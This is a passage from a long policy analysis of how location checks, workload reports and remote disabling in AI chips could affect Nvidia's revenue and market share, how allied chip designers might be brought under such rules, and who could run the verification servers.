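| American cloud services | Few on the same scale | Mostly buyers | Access to customers' data |
| Cisco in China | Yes, from Huawei | Buyers under state influence | Access to network traffic |
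| Huawei in allied countries | Yes, from Ericsson and Nokia | Governments | Access to traffic and power to disrupt networks |

Losses seem to depend most on whether customers have a comparable alternative. American outsourcers lost far more from the NSA disclosures than American cloud companies did. One plausible reason is that European and Indian firms could do much of the outsourcers' work, whereas few companies could match Amazon's cloud. Forrester did not test that explanation, and the outsourcing market was also larger to begin with.

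Government bans can cause large losses even when operators want to keep buying. Britain's operators had used Huawei equipment for years and would have preferred not to pay to replace it. It is harder to judge whether control over a device does more damage to sales than access to its user's information, because no two of these cases differ only in that respect. Buyers rejected the Clipper chip even though it could not switch off their telephones, so access to information can be enough to ruin a product if the information is sensitive and alternatives are cheap.

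A location check on an AI chip most resembles the cloud case. Most buyers outside China can decide for themselves, few can find a comparable chip without American technology, and the check gives an outsider information but no control. The location of a data centre also reveals much less than the files stored in it. This comparison suggests that many buyers would complain about tracking but keep buying.

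The comparison with American cloud providers after Snowden's disclosures has two weaknesses. Cloud customers could encrypt their data and keep using Amazon, whereas a chip owner cannot hide a chip's location and still pass a location check. The disclosures also implicated American companies in general, so switching from one to another did little good, but buyers could switch to AMD if only Nvidia shipped a governance feature.

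The satellite case is better evidence of how licensing affects sales than of how tracking does. Satellite makers lost sales mainly because licensing caused delays, even though the government approved almost every application. BIS's new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries could hurt Nvidia in the same way, whether or not its chips include a location check.

Clipper is a reasonable match for workload reports, which could expose a company's or ministry's secrets, but a poor one for location checks. The encryption limits and Nvidia's 2021 mining limiter resemble a cap on a chip's speed because they made the product itself worse. Huawei's exclusion is the most relevant warning about remote disabling, because governments feared a foreign power could shut down an essential network.

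The satellite case also suggests that a rival might take years to respond. European companies already knew how to build good satellites in 1999, but six years passed before an ITAR-free one reached orbit. Steady chip sales in the first year or two of a mandate would therefore be weak evidence that foreign suppliers were not preparing a substitute.

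## How large could the penalty be in revenue and market share?

No think tank, trade association or government office appears to have published an estimate of how much governance features would reduce chipmakers' sales. A rough calculation from Nvidia's accounts suggests that, while AI chips are scarce, location checks would reduce its data-centre revenue by about $1 billion a year, or 0.25 percent. The loss could be four times as large once supply catches up with demand. Both figures depend on guesses about buyers' behaviour and could easily be several times too high or too low.

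The Congressional Budget Office estimated that giving the government information under the Chip Security Act would cost companies less than $214 million a year. That figure is the legal threshold for a large mandate on business, not a forecast of what companies would spend. The estimate also leaves out lost sales.

### The nearest published estimates

Three studies estimate what US chipmakers lose when they can no longer sell to some or all Chinese customers. In *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) modelled the restrictions of the time and a complete ban. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned their study. Federal Reserve economists Crosignani and Silva measured how far the market value of US suppliers fell after Washington restricted sales to their Chinese customers. In *Decoupling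 Risks*, Long (2025) calculated for the think tank ITIF what US chipmakers would lose if they left the Chinese market entirely.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varas and Varadarajan, milder case | Annual US chip revenue if existing restrictions continued | Down $36 billion (16%); world share falls from 48% to 40% |
| Varas and Varadarajan, severe case | Annual US chip revenue after a complete ban | Down $83 billion (37%); world share falls to 30% |
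| Crosignani and Silva | Market value of affected US suppliers | Down $130 billion |
| Long | First-year US chip sales after losing all of China | Down $77 billion (24%) |

Varas and Varadarajan divided chips into 32 product lines and judged how easily Chinese buyers could replace the American products in each. In the milder case, they assumed that buyers would replace 50 to 100 percent of their American purchases where a well-established foreign rival had at least 10 percent of the world market. They assumed that buyers would replace none where US suppliers had more than 90 percent.

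About $19 billion of the estimated $36 billion loss comes from Chinese companies that are free to keep buying American chips but look for other suppliers as a precaution. This is the closest parallel in the three studies to a buyer rejecting a governance feature. But Varas and Varadarajan calculated the $19 billion from percentages they assumed, not from observed purchases.

Their forecast has not come true so far. They expected most of the loss within two to three years, but the US share of the world chip market was 50.4 percent in 2024, according to Long, and American companies still supplied half of China's demand. By then, Washington had tightened its restrictions well beyond those in the milder case. But the AI boom increased American sales, so the US share might have been even higher without the restrictions.

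Under the 90 percent rule, a US-wide location check on AI accelerators would cause no loss, because US companies supplied about 97 percent of the computing power in Voronoi's late-2025 figures. That prediction is too optimistic, since Malaysia is seriously considering Huawei's chips. Still, the large losses in the BCG study depend on foreign rivals that barely exist in this market.

The $130 billion in the Federal Reserve study is a fall in market value, not lost revenue. A company's market value reflects the profit that investors expect over many years, so a fall in annual profit can reduce it by many times as much. If investors valued the affected suppliers at 20 times their annual profit, the fall would correspond to an expected loss of $6.5 billion a year in profit. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds* reports that the average supplier lost $857 million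 in market value, which implies that about 150 suppliers were affected. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a study of US mutual funds, found that the suppliers' share prices later recovered, so temporary selling may explain part of the fall.

The same research found that suppliers formed no new relationships with customers at home or in allied countries to replace those they lost in the three years after the controls, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog. *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that foreign companies may prefer suppliers less likely to burden them with future restrictions. This gives the chipmakers' argument some support, although the suppliers were dealing with export bans, not with features in their products.

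Long's $77 billion covers memory, sensors and car chips as well as AI accelerators. Long also gives losses of $38.4 billion, $19.2 billion and $7.7 billion for partial restrictions, but these come from assuming that US companies would lose 50, 25 or 10 percent of their Chinese sales. Chinese chipmakers would gain only $9 billion of the $77 billion, with most of the rest going to companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. Companies there are much weaker in AI accelerators, so a buyer who rejected American accelerators would have fewer alternative suppliers than a buyer of other chips.

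### Why losing a market is an upper bound

Long's largest figure describes customers who can no longer buy American chips, even if they want to. Customers could still buy chips with a location check, and many would. A chipmaker could lose all of its sales in a country because of a governance feature only if the government there banned the chip or every customer left.

Long also counts every cancelled sale as a loss, although a chipmaker with a waiting list can sell the same chip to someone else.

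A mandate could cost more worldwide than China's $77 billion, because that upper bound applies only to China. Losing a tenth of sales in each of twenty countries could cost more than losing all sales in one.

### A formula for lost revenue

A simple formula separates the reasons why a feature might cost a chipmaker more or less:

Lost revenue = *R* × *e* × *w* × (1 − *r*)

- *R* is the chipmaker's revenue.
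- *e* is the share of that revenue that comes from buyers the rule affects.
- *w* is the share of those purchases that would go elsewhere, because the buyer wants to leave and can find another supplier.
- *r* is the share of the freed chips that the chipmaker sells to other customers.

Suppose a company has revenue of 100, with 40 percent from affected buyers (*e* = 0.4). If a fifth of that business leaves (*w* = 0.2), the company loses orders worth 8. If it sells three-quarters of the freed chips to other buyers (*r* = 0.75), it recovers 6, for a net loss of 2. If it finds no other buyers for those chips (*r* = 0), it loses all 8.

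A survey of buyers' opinions would overstate *w*, which includes only buyers who both want to leave and can find comparable chips elsewhere. If 20 percent of buyers wanted to leave but only a quarter of them could find comparable chips, *w* would be 5 percent. The formula leaves out buyers who would leave even if they had to go without chips, but there are probably few of them.

### Nvidia's revenue by region

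Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. That is a rate of $430 billion a year, which is a good figure for *R*. It includes networking equipment that the Act would not cover, but a buyer who left Nvidia would probably stop buying much of that too.

*e* is harder to find because Nvidia does not publish where customers use its chips. It reports revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered. The annual figures in the table come from its accounts on edgar.tools, and the half-year figures come from its report for the quarter to July 2026.

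| Headquarters of direct customer | Year to January 2026 | Half-year to July 2026 | Share of half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $149.6 billion | $123.8 billion | 70% |
| Taiwan | $42.3 billion | $39.0 billion | 22% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $19.7 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |
| Everywhere else | $4.3 billion | $2.6 billion | 1% |

Many of Nvidia's customers in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and the rest of Asia buy through manufacturers in Taiwan or the United States, which assemble chips into servers and ship them on. The table therefore understates these regions' combined share of Nvidia's revenue, which it puts at about 1 percent. Revenue from Taiwanese companies rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion between the first and second quarters of this financial year, and Taiwan's own data centres are very unlikely to have needed that much more equipment so quickly.

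Nvidia used to sort revenue by billing location, which was no better for this purpose. In the year to January 2025 it billed $23.7 billion to Singapore, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. When revenue is sorted by customers' headquarters instead, all countries outside the United States, Taiwan and China provided only $4.4 billion that year, so most of the Singapore sales must have gone to companies based elsewhere. Sorting by headquarters also raised the US figure for that year from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion.

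Revenue by customer type gives a better idea of *e*. The largest cloud and internet companies, which Nvidia calls hyperscale customers, provided $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter, and all other customers provided $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Most hyperscale customers are American and could comply by making declarations about their own chips. The buyers most likely to object are foreign neoclouds, telecom operators and governments. They are in the second group, which provided 44 percent of data-centre revenue but also includes American neoclouds, AI developers and ordinary companies.

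If about half of the second group's purchases are for foreign buyers, *e* is a little over 20 percent. If a quarter are, *e* is 11 percent. Values of 10, 20 and 40 percent therefore cover most of the plausible range, with 40 percent close to the maximum.

### Low, middle and high cases

No survey or market study gives *w* for an AI chip with a governance feature, so its values have to be guesses. The closest evidence is Forrester's 2014 survey, which suggests that about 9 percent of businesses outside the United States cut spending on American internet services because of surveillance. Those businesses were worried about the content of their data, and they may not have stopped buying altogether. A location check reveals much less, so 5 percent is a fairly cautious middle value for *w*.

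Workload reports and remote disabling are more intrusive, so both get higher values. The high cases allow for some governments banning the chips or telling state-owned companies not to buy them.

The low, middle and high cases combine the three values of *e* with resale rates of 90, 75 and 50 percent during the current shortage. The last column sets *r* to zero, which assumes Nvidia finds no other buyer for any freed chip.

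| Feature and case | *w* | Annual loss during the shortage | Annual loss with no resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check, low | 1% | 0.01% ($0.04 billion) | 0.1% ($0.4 billion) |
| Location check, middle | 5% | 0.25% ($1.1 billion) | 1% ($4.3 billion) |
| Location check, high | 15% | 3% ($13 billion) | 6% ($26 billion) |
| Workload report, low | 5% | 0.05% ($0.2 billion) | 0.5% ($2.2 billion) |
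| Workload report, middle | 15% | 0.75% ($3.2 billion) | 3% ($13 billion) |
| Workload report, high | 35% | 7% ($30 billion) | 14% ($60 billion) |
| Remote disabling, low | 10% | 0.1% ($0.4 billion) | 1% ($4.3 billion) |
| Remote disabling, middle | 30% | 1.5% ($6.5 billion) | 6% ($26 billion) |
| Remote disabling, high | 60% | 12% ($52 billion) | 24% ($103 billion) |

The extreme cases are unlikely, because each requires all three inputs to be low or all three to be high. The middle cases show how the features compare, but they are not averages. Remote disabling costs six times as much as a location check because the assumed *w* is six times as high.

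Rivals' output limits how fast the larger losses could happen. In the middle case for location checks, Nvidia loses 1 percent of its sales, or about 77,000 chips a year, to other suppliers. If only Nvidia had the feature, other GPU makers could supply those buyers by raising their combined output by 9 percent. If every US vendor had it, the buyers would have to find a foreign supplier. Huawei could replace only about 0.4 percent of Nvidia's output even if it exported a tenth of its 2026 production. The near-term loss under the Act would therefore probably be smaller than in the middle case.

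In the high case for remote disabling, buyers would move orders for 1.8 million chips elsewhere, more than twice what all other GPU makers together ship in a year. Buyers could only move that many orders over several years, as rivals expanded production.

The effect on market share would usually be small. Nvidia had 65.5 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, by Voronoi's count. If it lost 1 percent of its sales and rivals gained them all, its share would fall to 64.8 percent. If it lost 24 percent of its sales in the same way, its share would fall to about 50 percent. During a shortage the shares would hardly move, because every vendor is already selling nearly all it can make. Customers who left Nvidia would mostly take chips that its rivals would have sold to others.

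Even in the middle case with no resale, the penalty would be hard to see in market data, because DIGITIMES already expects a much larger fall in Nvidia's unit share in 2027.

### Would the losses force Nvidia to cut research?

The BCG study quantifies the trade associations' argument that foreign sales pay for research at home. In its severe case, $25 billion of the $83 billion loss comes from American companies cutting research and then falling behind. Little sign of such a decline has appeared so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied companies since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation.

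Nvidia could absorb most of the losses in the table without cutting research. In the high case for location checks during the shortage, it would lose about $10 billion a year in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of making its products). It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone, three times its operating expenses. A smaller chipmaker that earned little beyond its research budget could absorb much less before cutting research.

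### Direct costs and price cuts

The direct costs of location checks are tiny compared with Nvidia's sales. IAPS's most expensive network of landmark servers would cost the company 0.003 percent of its data-centre revenue, and the full $214 million threshold would equal 0.05 percent.

The cost of audits could be more noticeable for small customers. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and a site needs two a year. A neocloud with 200 chips at the site would pay $500 per chip each year, or 1.25 percent of a $40,000 chip's price. With 10,000 chips, the cost would fall to $10 per chip. Nvidia might have to pay for some of these audits to keep its smallest customers.

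Price cuts could cost more than lost customers. Buyers who stay might still bargain for a discount. If *d* is the average discount that Nvidia gives the affected buyers who stay, the formula becomes:

Total loss = *R* × *e* × [*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*d*]

In the middle case for location checks, a 2 percent discount to every customer who stayed would reduce Nvidia's revenue by $1.6 billion a year, compared with $1.1 billion from lost sales. The difference in profit would be larger, because Nvidia avoids production costs when it loses a sale but not when it gives a discount. At its current margin, the lost sales would reduce gross profit by about $0.8 billion, while the discount would reduce it by the full $1.6 billion.

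Buyers have little power to demand discounts while they wait six months or more for chips. A discount would also be hard for outsiders to detect. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to 71–72 percent in the current quarter, much more than a 2 percent discount to a fifth of its customers would lower it.

### Which input matters most?

In the middle case for location checks, the loss is $1.1 billion a year. Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help most.

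| Input | Range | Resulting annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue (*R*) | 20% lower to 20% higher | $0.9–1.3 billion |
| Share from affected buyers (*e*) | 10–40% | $0.5–2.2 billion |
| Share leaving (*w*) | 1–15% | $0.2–3.2 billion |
| Share resold (*r*) | 90% to none | $0.4–4.3 billion |
| Discount to those who stay (*d*) | None to 5% | $1.1–5.2 billion |

Among the formula's original four inputs, *w* has the widest proportional range, with its highest value 15 times its lowest, but *r* can produce the largest loss. The loss is also sensitive to small errors in a high resale rate. If Nvidia resold 80 percent of the freed chips instead of 90 percent, its loss would double.

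If chips were not scarce, Nvidia would also tend to resell fewer of them and give larger discounts. If it could resell nothing and had to give a 5 percent discount, the loss would reach $8.4 billion, nearly eight times the starting figure, with no change in how much buyers disliked tracking. The state of the chip market could therefore matter more than moderate changes in buyers' opinions.

Better data would be easiest to get for *e*. If Nvidia published its revenue by the country where its chips are installed and by the nationality of their owners, outsiders could replace the 10 to 40 percent range with a single figure. Nvidia may eventually get much of that information from its tracking software.

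### What if the shortage ends?

The shortage continues for now. Jensen Huang said in August that "demand is accelerating" (Nvidia, 2026), and delivery times were still long in November. In an ordinary market, resale would probably be much harder, as the suppliers in the Federal Reserve study found.

A company can have a resale rate of 100 percent and still lose sales later. Suppose it can make 100 chips a year. Customers order 120 in the first year and 90 in each of the next two, and those who cannot get chips wait. The company sells 100 every year, or 300 in total, because the 20 unfilled orders from the first year use up the spare capacity in the next two.

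Now suppose that buyers of 8 chips leave in the first year because of a governance feature. The company still sells 100 chips in each of the first two years, so it appears to have lost nothing. But the waiting list runs out sooner, so the company loses all 8 sales in the third year, when it sells 92 chips instead of 100.

A resale makes up for a lost sale only if the new customer would otherwise have given up or bought from a rival. Some would have, since AI developers often cannot wait a year for chips. The loss from customers leaving during a long shortage is therefore between zero and the figures without resale, and part of it comes after the shortage ends.

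Nvidia has also committed to buying far more components. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, which is more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate. Nvidia can cancel or change some of these agreements, but if demand fell sharply, it could have to pay for parts it no longer needed, as it did after the H20 ban. Losing a buyer at that point could cost Nvidia more than the profit on the sale.

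Some of today's demand depends on Nvidia's own financial support. By July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to rent computing from AI clouds that buy its equipment, although it pays less if other customers use the capacity. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments at an Ohio site that will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively. Customers like these could take chips that foreign buyers rejected. But Nvidia would take on more financial risk to replace the lost sales, and the formula does not count that risk as a cost.

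Shorter delivery times would be an early sign that resale was getting harder. If the wait for B300s fell from many months to a few weeks while Nvidia's stock of finished chips grew, the figures that assume no resale would become the better guide. Foreign buyers would also have more leverage to ask for discounts, and rivals would have chips to offer them.

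## Would requiring the features from every allied vendor remove the disadvantage?

Requiring the features from every allied vendor would remove the disadvantage among those vendors, but not against Huawei. For now, it would add little to a US-wide rule, because chip designers in allied countries sell few accelerators. It would matter more as a precaution, because it would stop any of those designers from growing by selling chips without the features.

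### The example with wider rules

The earlier hypothetical market had two US vendors, A and B, and a Chinese vendor, C. The feature lowered A's attractiveness score by 0.3, which cut its weight from 80 to 59.3. If B also ships the feature, B's weight falls from 15 to 11.1 and the total falls to 75.4.

| Who ships the feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| A only | 74.8% | 18.9% | 6.3% |
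| A and B | 78.6% | 14.7% | 6.6% |
| A and B, if C cannot expand | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| All three | 80% | 15% | 5% |

A loses 1.4 percentage points under the common rule instead of 5.2. Both vendors lose some buyers to C, but the ratio of A's sales to B's does not change because their scores fall by the same amount. If C has no spare chips, A and B divide the remaining 95 percent of the market in the old ratio and neither loses any share. Today's market is close to that case because Huawei's supply is limited.

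A common rule may keep a vendor's market share stable, but it cannot prevent the sales lost because some buyers may delay a purchase or do without. Suppose that 10 potential buyers stay out of the market for every 100 who buy, and that all three vendors then ship the feature. A's share stays at 80 percent, but more buyers stay out, so A sells about 77.5 chips where it used to sell 80.

The example also shows why an ally might prefer not to join. Suppose B is in an allied country instead of the United States. B would have 14.7 percent of the market if its government adopted the rule and 18.9 percent if its government exempted B. The exemption would raise B's sales by 28 percent and reduce A's share by another 3.8 points. If B's government cared only about B's sales, it would support the rule in principle but delay applying it.

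In the real market, this incentive is still small. US companies supplied about 97 percent of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Voronoi, and Huawei supplied most of the rest. If allied designers had 0.5 percent of the market, Huawei had 3 percent and US vendors had everything else, binding the allied designers would reduce US vendors' loss by less than 0.2 percentage points of market share, assuming the same fall of 0.3.

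### The allied chip designers

Several allied countries have companies that design accelerators, but none sells them on anything like Nvidia's scale.

| Country | Designer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Rebellions | Valued at about $1.4 billion in September 2025 |
| South Korea | FuriosaAI | Turned down a reported $800 million offer from Meta in 2025 |
| Japan | Preferred Networks | Runs its MN-Core chips largely in its own computers |
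| Taiwan | MediaTek | Revenue of about $16 billion in 2024, mostly from phones and other consumer devices |
| France | VSORA | Raised $46 million in 2025 |
| Britain | Graphcore | Sold to Japan's SoftBank in 2024 for a reported $600 million |
| Israel | Hailo | Valued at about $1.2 billion in 2024; its chips go into cameras and cars |

The AI boom has probably raised some of these values since, but Nvidia's data-centre business takes in more than $1 billion a day. Israel has much more design talent than the table suggests, but American companies own its most important teams. Amazon's Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs and Intel's Gaudi from Habana Labs, both founded in Israel, so a US-wide rule would already cover those chips.

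Some allied chips are powerful enough for a buyer to consider. Rebellions advertises about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its Rebel-Quad. That works out to roughly 16,000 on the BIS scale, close to the score of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A ministry that wanted to run a few models without American tracking could use such a chip. Hailo's products score in the hundreds, and the rule would not cover them.

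CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* predicts that the Chip Security Act could create openings for chipmakers in Europe and Israel, which could present themselves as politically neutral. Buyers might choose them for that neutrality, even if their chips were no better. This is plausible for small government orders. But CSIS doesn't estimate how many chips these countries could supply, and their designers would have to compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity and memory.

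An exempt designer could still become a problem within a few years. A start-up that shipped 10,000 accelerators a year and doubled its output annually would pass 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 volume in three years. Its government would find it harder to impose the rule once the company had customers and jobs to protect, so it would be easiest to bind allied designers before then.

### Three ways to bind them

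The most obvious way to require the features from every allied vendor is for each ally to pass a matching law. National laws would have the clearest legitimacy, and each government could inspect its own companies. But they would be slow, and small differences between them could bring back the disadvantage. If the United States accepted a company's declaration about its chips while South Korea demanded timed checks, Korean vendors would face the stricter requirement.

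Allies could reduce that problem by agreeing on what a check must achieve. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) propose four tests: a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways of geolocating a chip. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed checks passed. The group also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. By those four tests, both the declarations in the US bill and the inventory software companies already use would be too weak for a common rule.

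A second way is the foreign direct product rule, which needs no consent from the ally. A chip from a foreign factory comes under US export law if it meets three conditions:

- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on equipment derived from them.
- It passes the performance threshold.
- It is going to a country or company that the rule covers.

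Nearly every allied accelerator that passes the threshold would meet the first condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls it "extremely challenging" to pass the threshold without American technology, software and tools.

US jurisdiction over a Korean chip is fairly clear if the chip is going to Saudi Arabia but doubtful if it is going to France. BIS applied its AI chip controls to China in 2022 and to several more groups of countries, including the Gulf states, in 2023. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS does not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement but has never formally removed it from the regulations.

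This uncertainty would probably also apply to the Chip Security Act. As Rehman quotes it, the House committee's version covers chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country". Those words could apply to a Korean designer's chips, but probably only where US export law already does. The waiver conditions in Huizenga's June text give the Commerce Department a reason to try to extend its controls to foreign chips before it relaxes the requirements for American companies.

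The third way is to set conditions at the factories. Intel's Jason Grebe told a House subcommittee that Taiwan has more than 90 percent of the world's advanced logic production (S&P Global, 2026). Almost all high-bandwidth memory from outside China comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If those three countries barred their factories from supplying any powerful accelerator that lacks a location check, a chip designer in France or Israel would have almost no suppliers outside China. An effective rule might therefore need only Taiwan and South Korea to join the United States.

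The June text exempts contract manufacturers that did not design the chip, so requiring the features from every allied vendor would take a separate rule. That rule would also expose Taiwan and South Korea to most of the retaliation from China. Samsung and SK Hynix both have large memory plants there. In October 2025 Beijing announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule, covering foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths, but suspended it a month later.

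Customers can also mislead factories. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A designer could similarly avoid a tracking condition by lying about a chip's performance.

### What allied designers already have to do

US rules already reach allied designers through those factories. Under the 2025 rule, a contract manufacturer must presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip that needs a licence. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

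- The designer is on a US list of approved companies. The list includes Infineon of Germany, MediaTek of Taiwan, NXP of the Netherlands and Sony of Japan, as well as Nvidia and AMD.
- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of many allied countries and agrees to answer questions about itself. BIS calls such a company "authorized".
- A trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a concern.

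The manufacturer reports to BIS every quarter the models and quantities of controlled chips that each of its authorized designers bought. BIS put this duty on the manufacturers because only a few can make such chips. Israel is in neither of the country groups that qualify for authorized status, so an Israeli accelerator designer would need to be on the approved list.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Designers originally had to apply for full approval by April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer that has applied can remain authorized for only 180 days. BIS expects the extension to lead to 20 more approved designers. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at BIS, told S&P Global that the extension preserves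 the status quo for allied companies. Others saw the extension as a sign that the bureau had fallen behind.

These rules don't require any governance features, and the reports stop once the manufacturer has supplied the chips. But BIS already considers whether an applicant can guard against diversion and misuse of computing resources. BIS could perhaps make location checks a condition of approval, which would bind allied accelerator designers without a treaty or a new foreign law. Their governments would probably object as strongly as they have to other US rules that apply abroad.

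### Earlier attempts at common controls

The closest precedent is the export controls on chipmaking tools. The United States restricted sales of advanced tools to China in October 2022, while Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell theirs. After months of negotiation, Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' that September. American toolmakers faced stricter rules than their foreign rivals for nine to eleven months, and some differences remained afterwards, especially over who could service machines already in China.

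The gap caused no obvious rush from American to Japanese suppliers. In early 2024, China provided more than 40 percent of revenue at the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research and at their Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Chinese factories were buying all the uncontrolled equipment they could get, and this boom could have hidden some switching, much as the AI chip shortage could today.

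Washington has also rewarded allies that adopt matching rules. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended US jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking tools but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. A similar offer for AI chips would let an ally choose between running its own location checks and having BIS regulate its companies.

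The MATCH Act, now on its way into the defence bill, would give allies less choice. They would have 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools with America's. Faisal reports that negotiators have softened it a little, so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. China provides about 20 percent of ASML's sales. JPMorgan estimates the proposed controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

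Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands in opposing the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He also insisted that Europe's own controls allowed "no leakage", as Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported, and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

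A location check would cost allied companies far less than the MATCH Act, because they could keep selling to the same customers. Europe also has no accelerator maker comparable to ASML to protect. But the Dutch government argues that it must decide its own export controls, and that argument would apply equally to a US rule about chips, even if the rule cost Dutch companies nothing.

Governments have agreed on controls before and then abandoned them. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, agreed to restrict mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. The US government had wanted other countries to adopt limits so that US exporters would not be at a disadvantage. But each member decided for itself how to license exports, the controls did not cover software in the public domain, and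 non-members such as Israel could sell freely. France and Germany both moved towards supporting strong encryption in 1999, and the members dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000.

Common controls should be easier to maintain on AI chips than on encryption, because anyone could copy an encryption program, while only a few factories can make advanced accelerators. The encryption case still shows the risk of relying on national discretion. A government could sign an agreement on location checks and then grant its own companies generous exceptions.

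### What allied governments think of tracking

The European ministers objected to controls on toolmakers, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of how they would respond to the Chip Security Act. They seem to accept the aim of keeping advanced technology from the Chinese military but dislike having Washington write their laws. If so, they would be more likely to accept a jointly negotiated tracking rule than one that came with a 150-day deadline.

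Some Asian governments have used their own laws to support American controls. Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its export-control list in June 2025. The following month Malaysia, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. Malaysia's rule has the same purpose as location verification, but it depends on traders to declare their shipments. Both decisions suggest that governments will sometimes help to police the chip trade when they are in charge of enforcement.

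An allied government might support a common rule to please Washington but still hesitate to buy American-monitored chips for its own ministries. CSIS compares the chips to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying. It lists their concerns as US control through the aircraft's software, rising costs and strategic autonomy. The comparison probably overstates the risk to chipmakers, because European air forces can buy a good European fighter instead, while European ministries have no comparable European alternative to American accelerators. A location check also gives Washington no control over the chip.

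Distrust could leave American vendors at a disadvantage even if every allied vendor shipped the same feature. In the three-vendor example, suppose B is a Korean company and buyers mind its feature less because South Korea's government runs the checks. If A's score falls by 0.3 and B's by only 0.1, A gets 76.1 percent of the market and B gets 17.4 percent. A loses 3.9 points even though the rule is formally the same for both companies. If both scores fell by only 0.1, A would keep 79.6 percent.

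### Who would run the verification servers?

Control of the servers is therefore a commercial question as well as a security one. According to CSIS, the trusted network that a timed check relies on does not yet exist, and building it would take considerable international coordination. In a February 2026 paper, the American Security Fund, which supports the Act, and GeoComply, which sells location technology, expect "trusted entities" in friendly countries to control the network, but they do not name those entities.

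Nvidia could give its chips' public keys to several governments without giving any of them control over the chips. The firmware would also have to respond to each approved server.

| Who controls the servers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The US government or a US company | Quick to set up; BIS would trust the results | Wary buyers would trust it least |
| Several allied governments | No single country could invent or hide a failed check | Slower to set up; outsiders may still see it as American |
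| A neutral international body | Most acceptable to non-aligned countries | Congress may reject it; members could delay or block action |

The cost should not prevent allies from sharing control. If ten countries split the cost of the largest network IAPS describes, each would pay $1.25 million a year.

Shared control would also make the results more reliable. The American Security Fund and GeoComply propose that servers at fixed places regularly time signals to one another, so that a server reporting false delays would stand out. Operators could go further by accepting a result only if two out of three nearby servers, each under a different government, agreed. If each operator had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting falsely, the chance that at least two did so would be about 0.7 percent. This rule would protect buyers from false accusations and Washington from false passes. The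 chance of error would be higher if the operators influenced one another, as close allies of the United States might. All three servers would also have to be near enough to the chip for their timings to be useful.

Neutral monitoring has worked in other fields. The organisation that watches for nuclear explosions under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 monitoring facilities around the world and shares their data with all its member states. It has done this for decades, even though the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force. But its stations only have to detect explosions, whereas a body that tracked chips would have to tell BIS when one went missing, and non-aligned members might not want to help the United States enforce rules against China.

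As a compromise, the host country or a shared body could run the servers and tell BIS only which chips had failed. Indonesia might find this easier to accept than reporting directly to Washington, but the June text lets the Commerce Department demand much more than a list of failures.

### What Chinese participation would change

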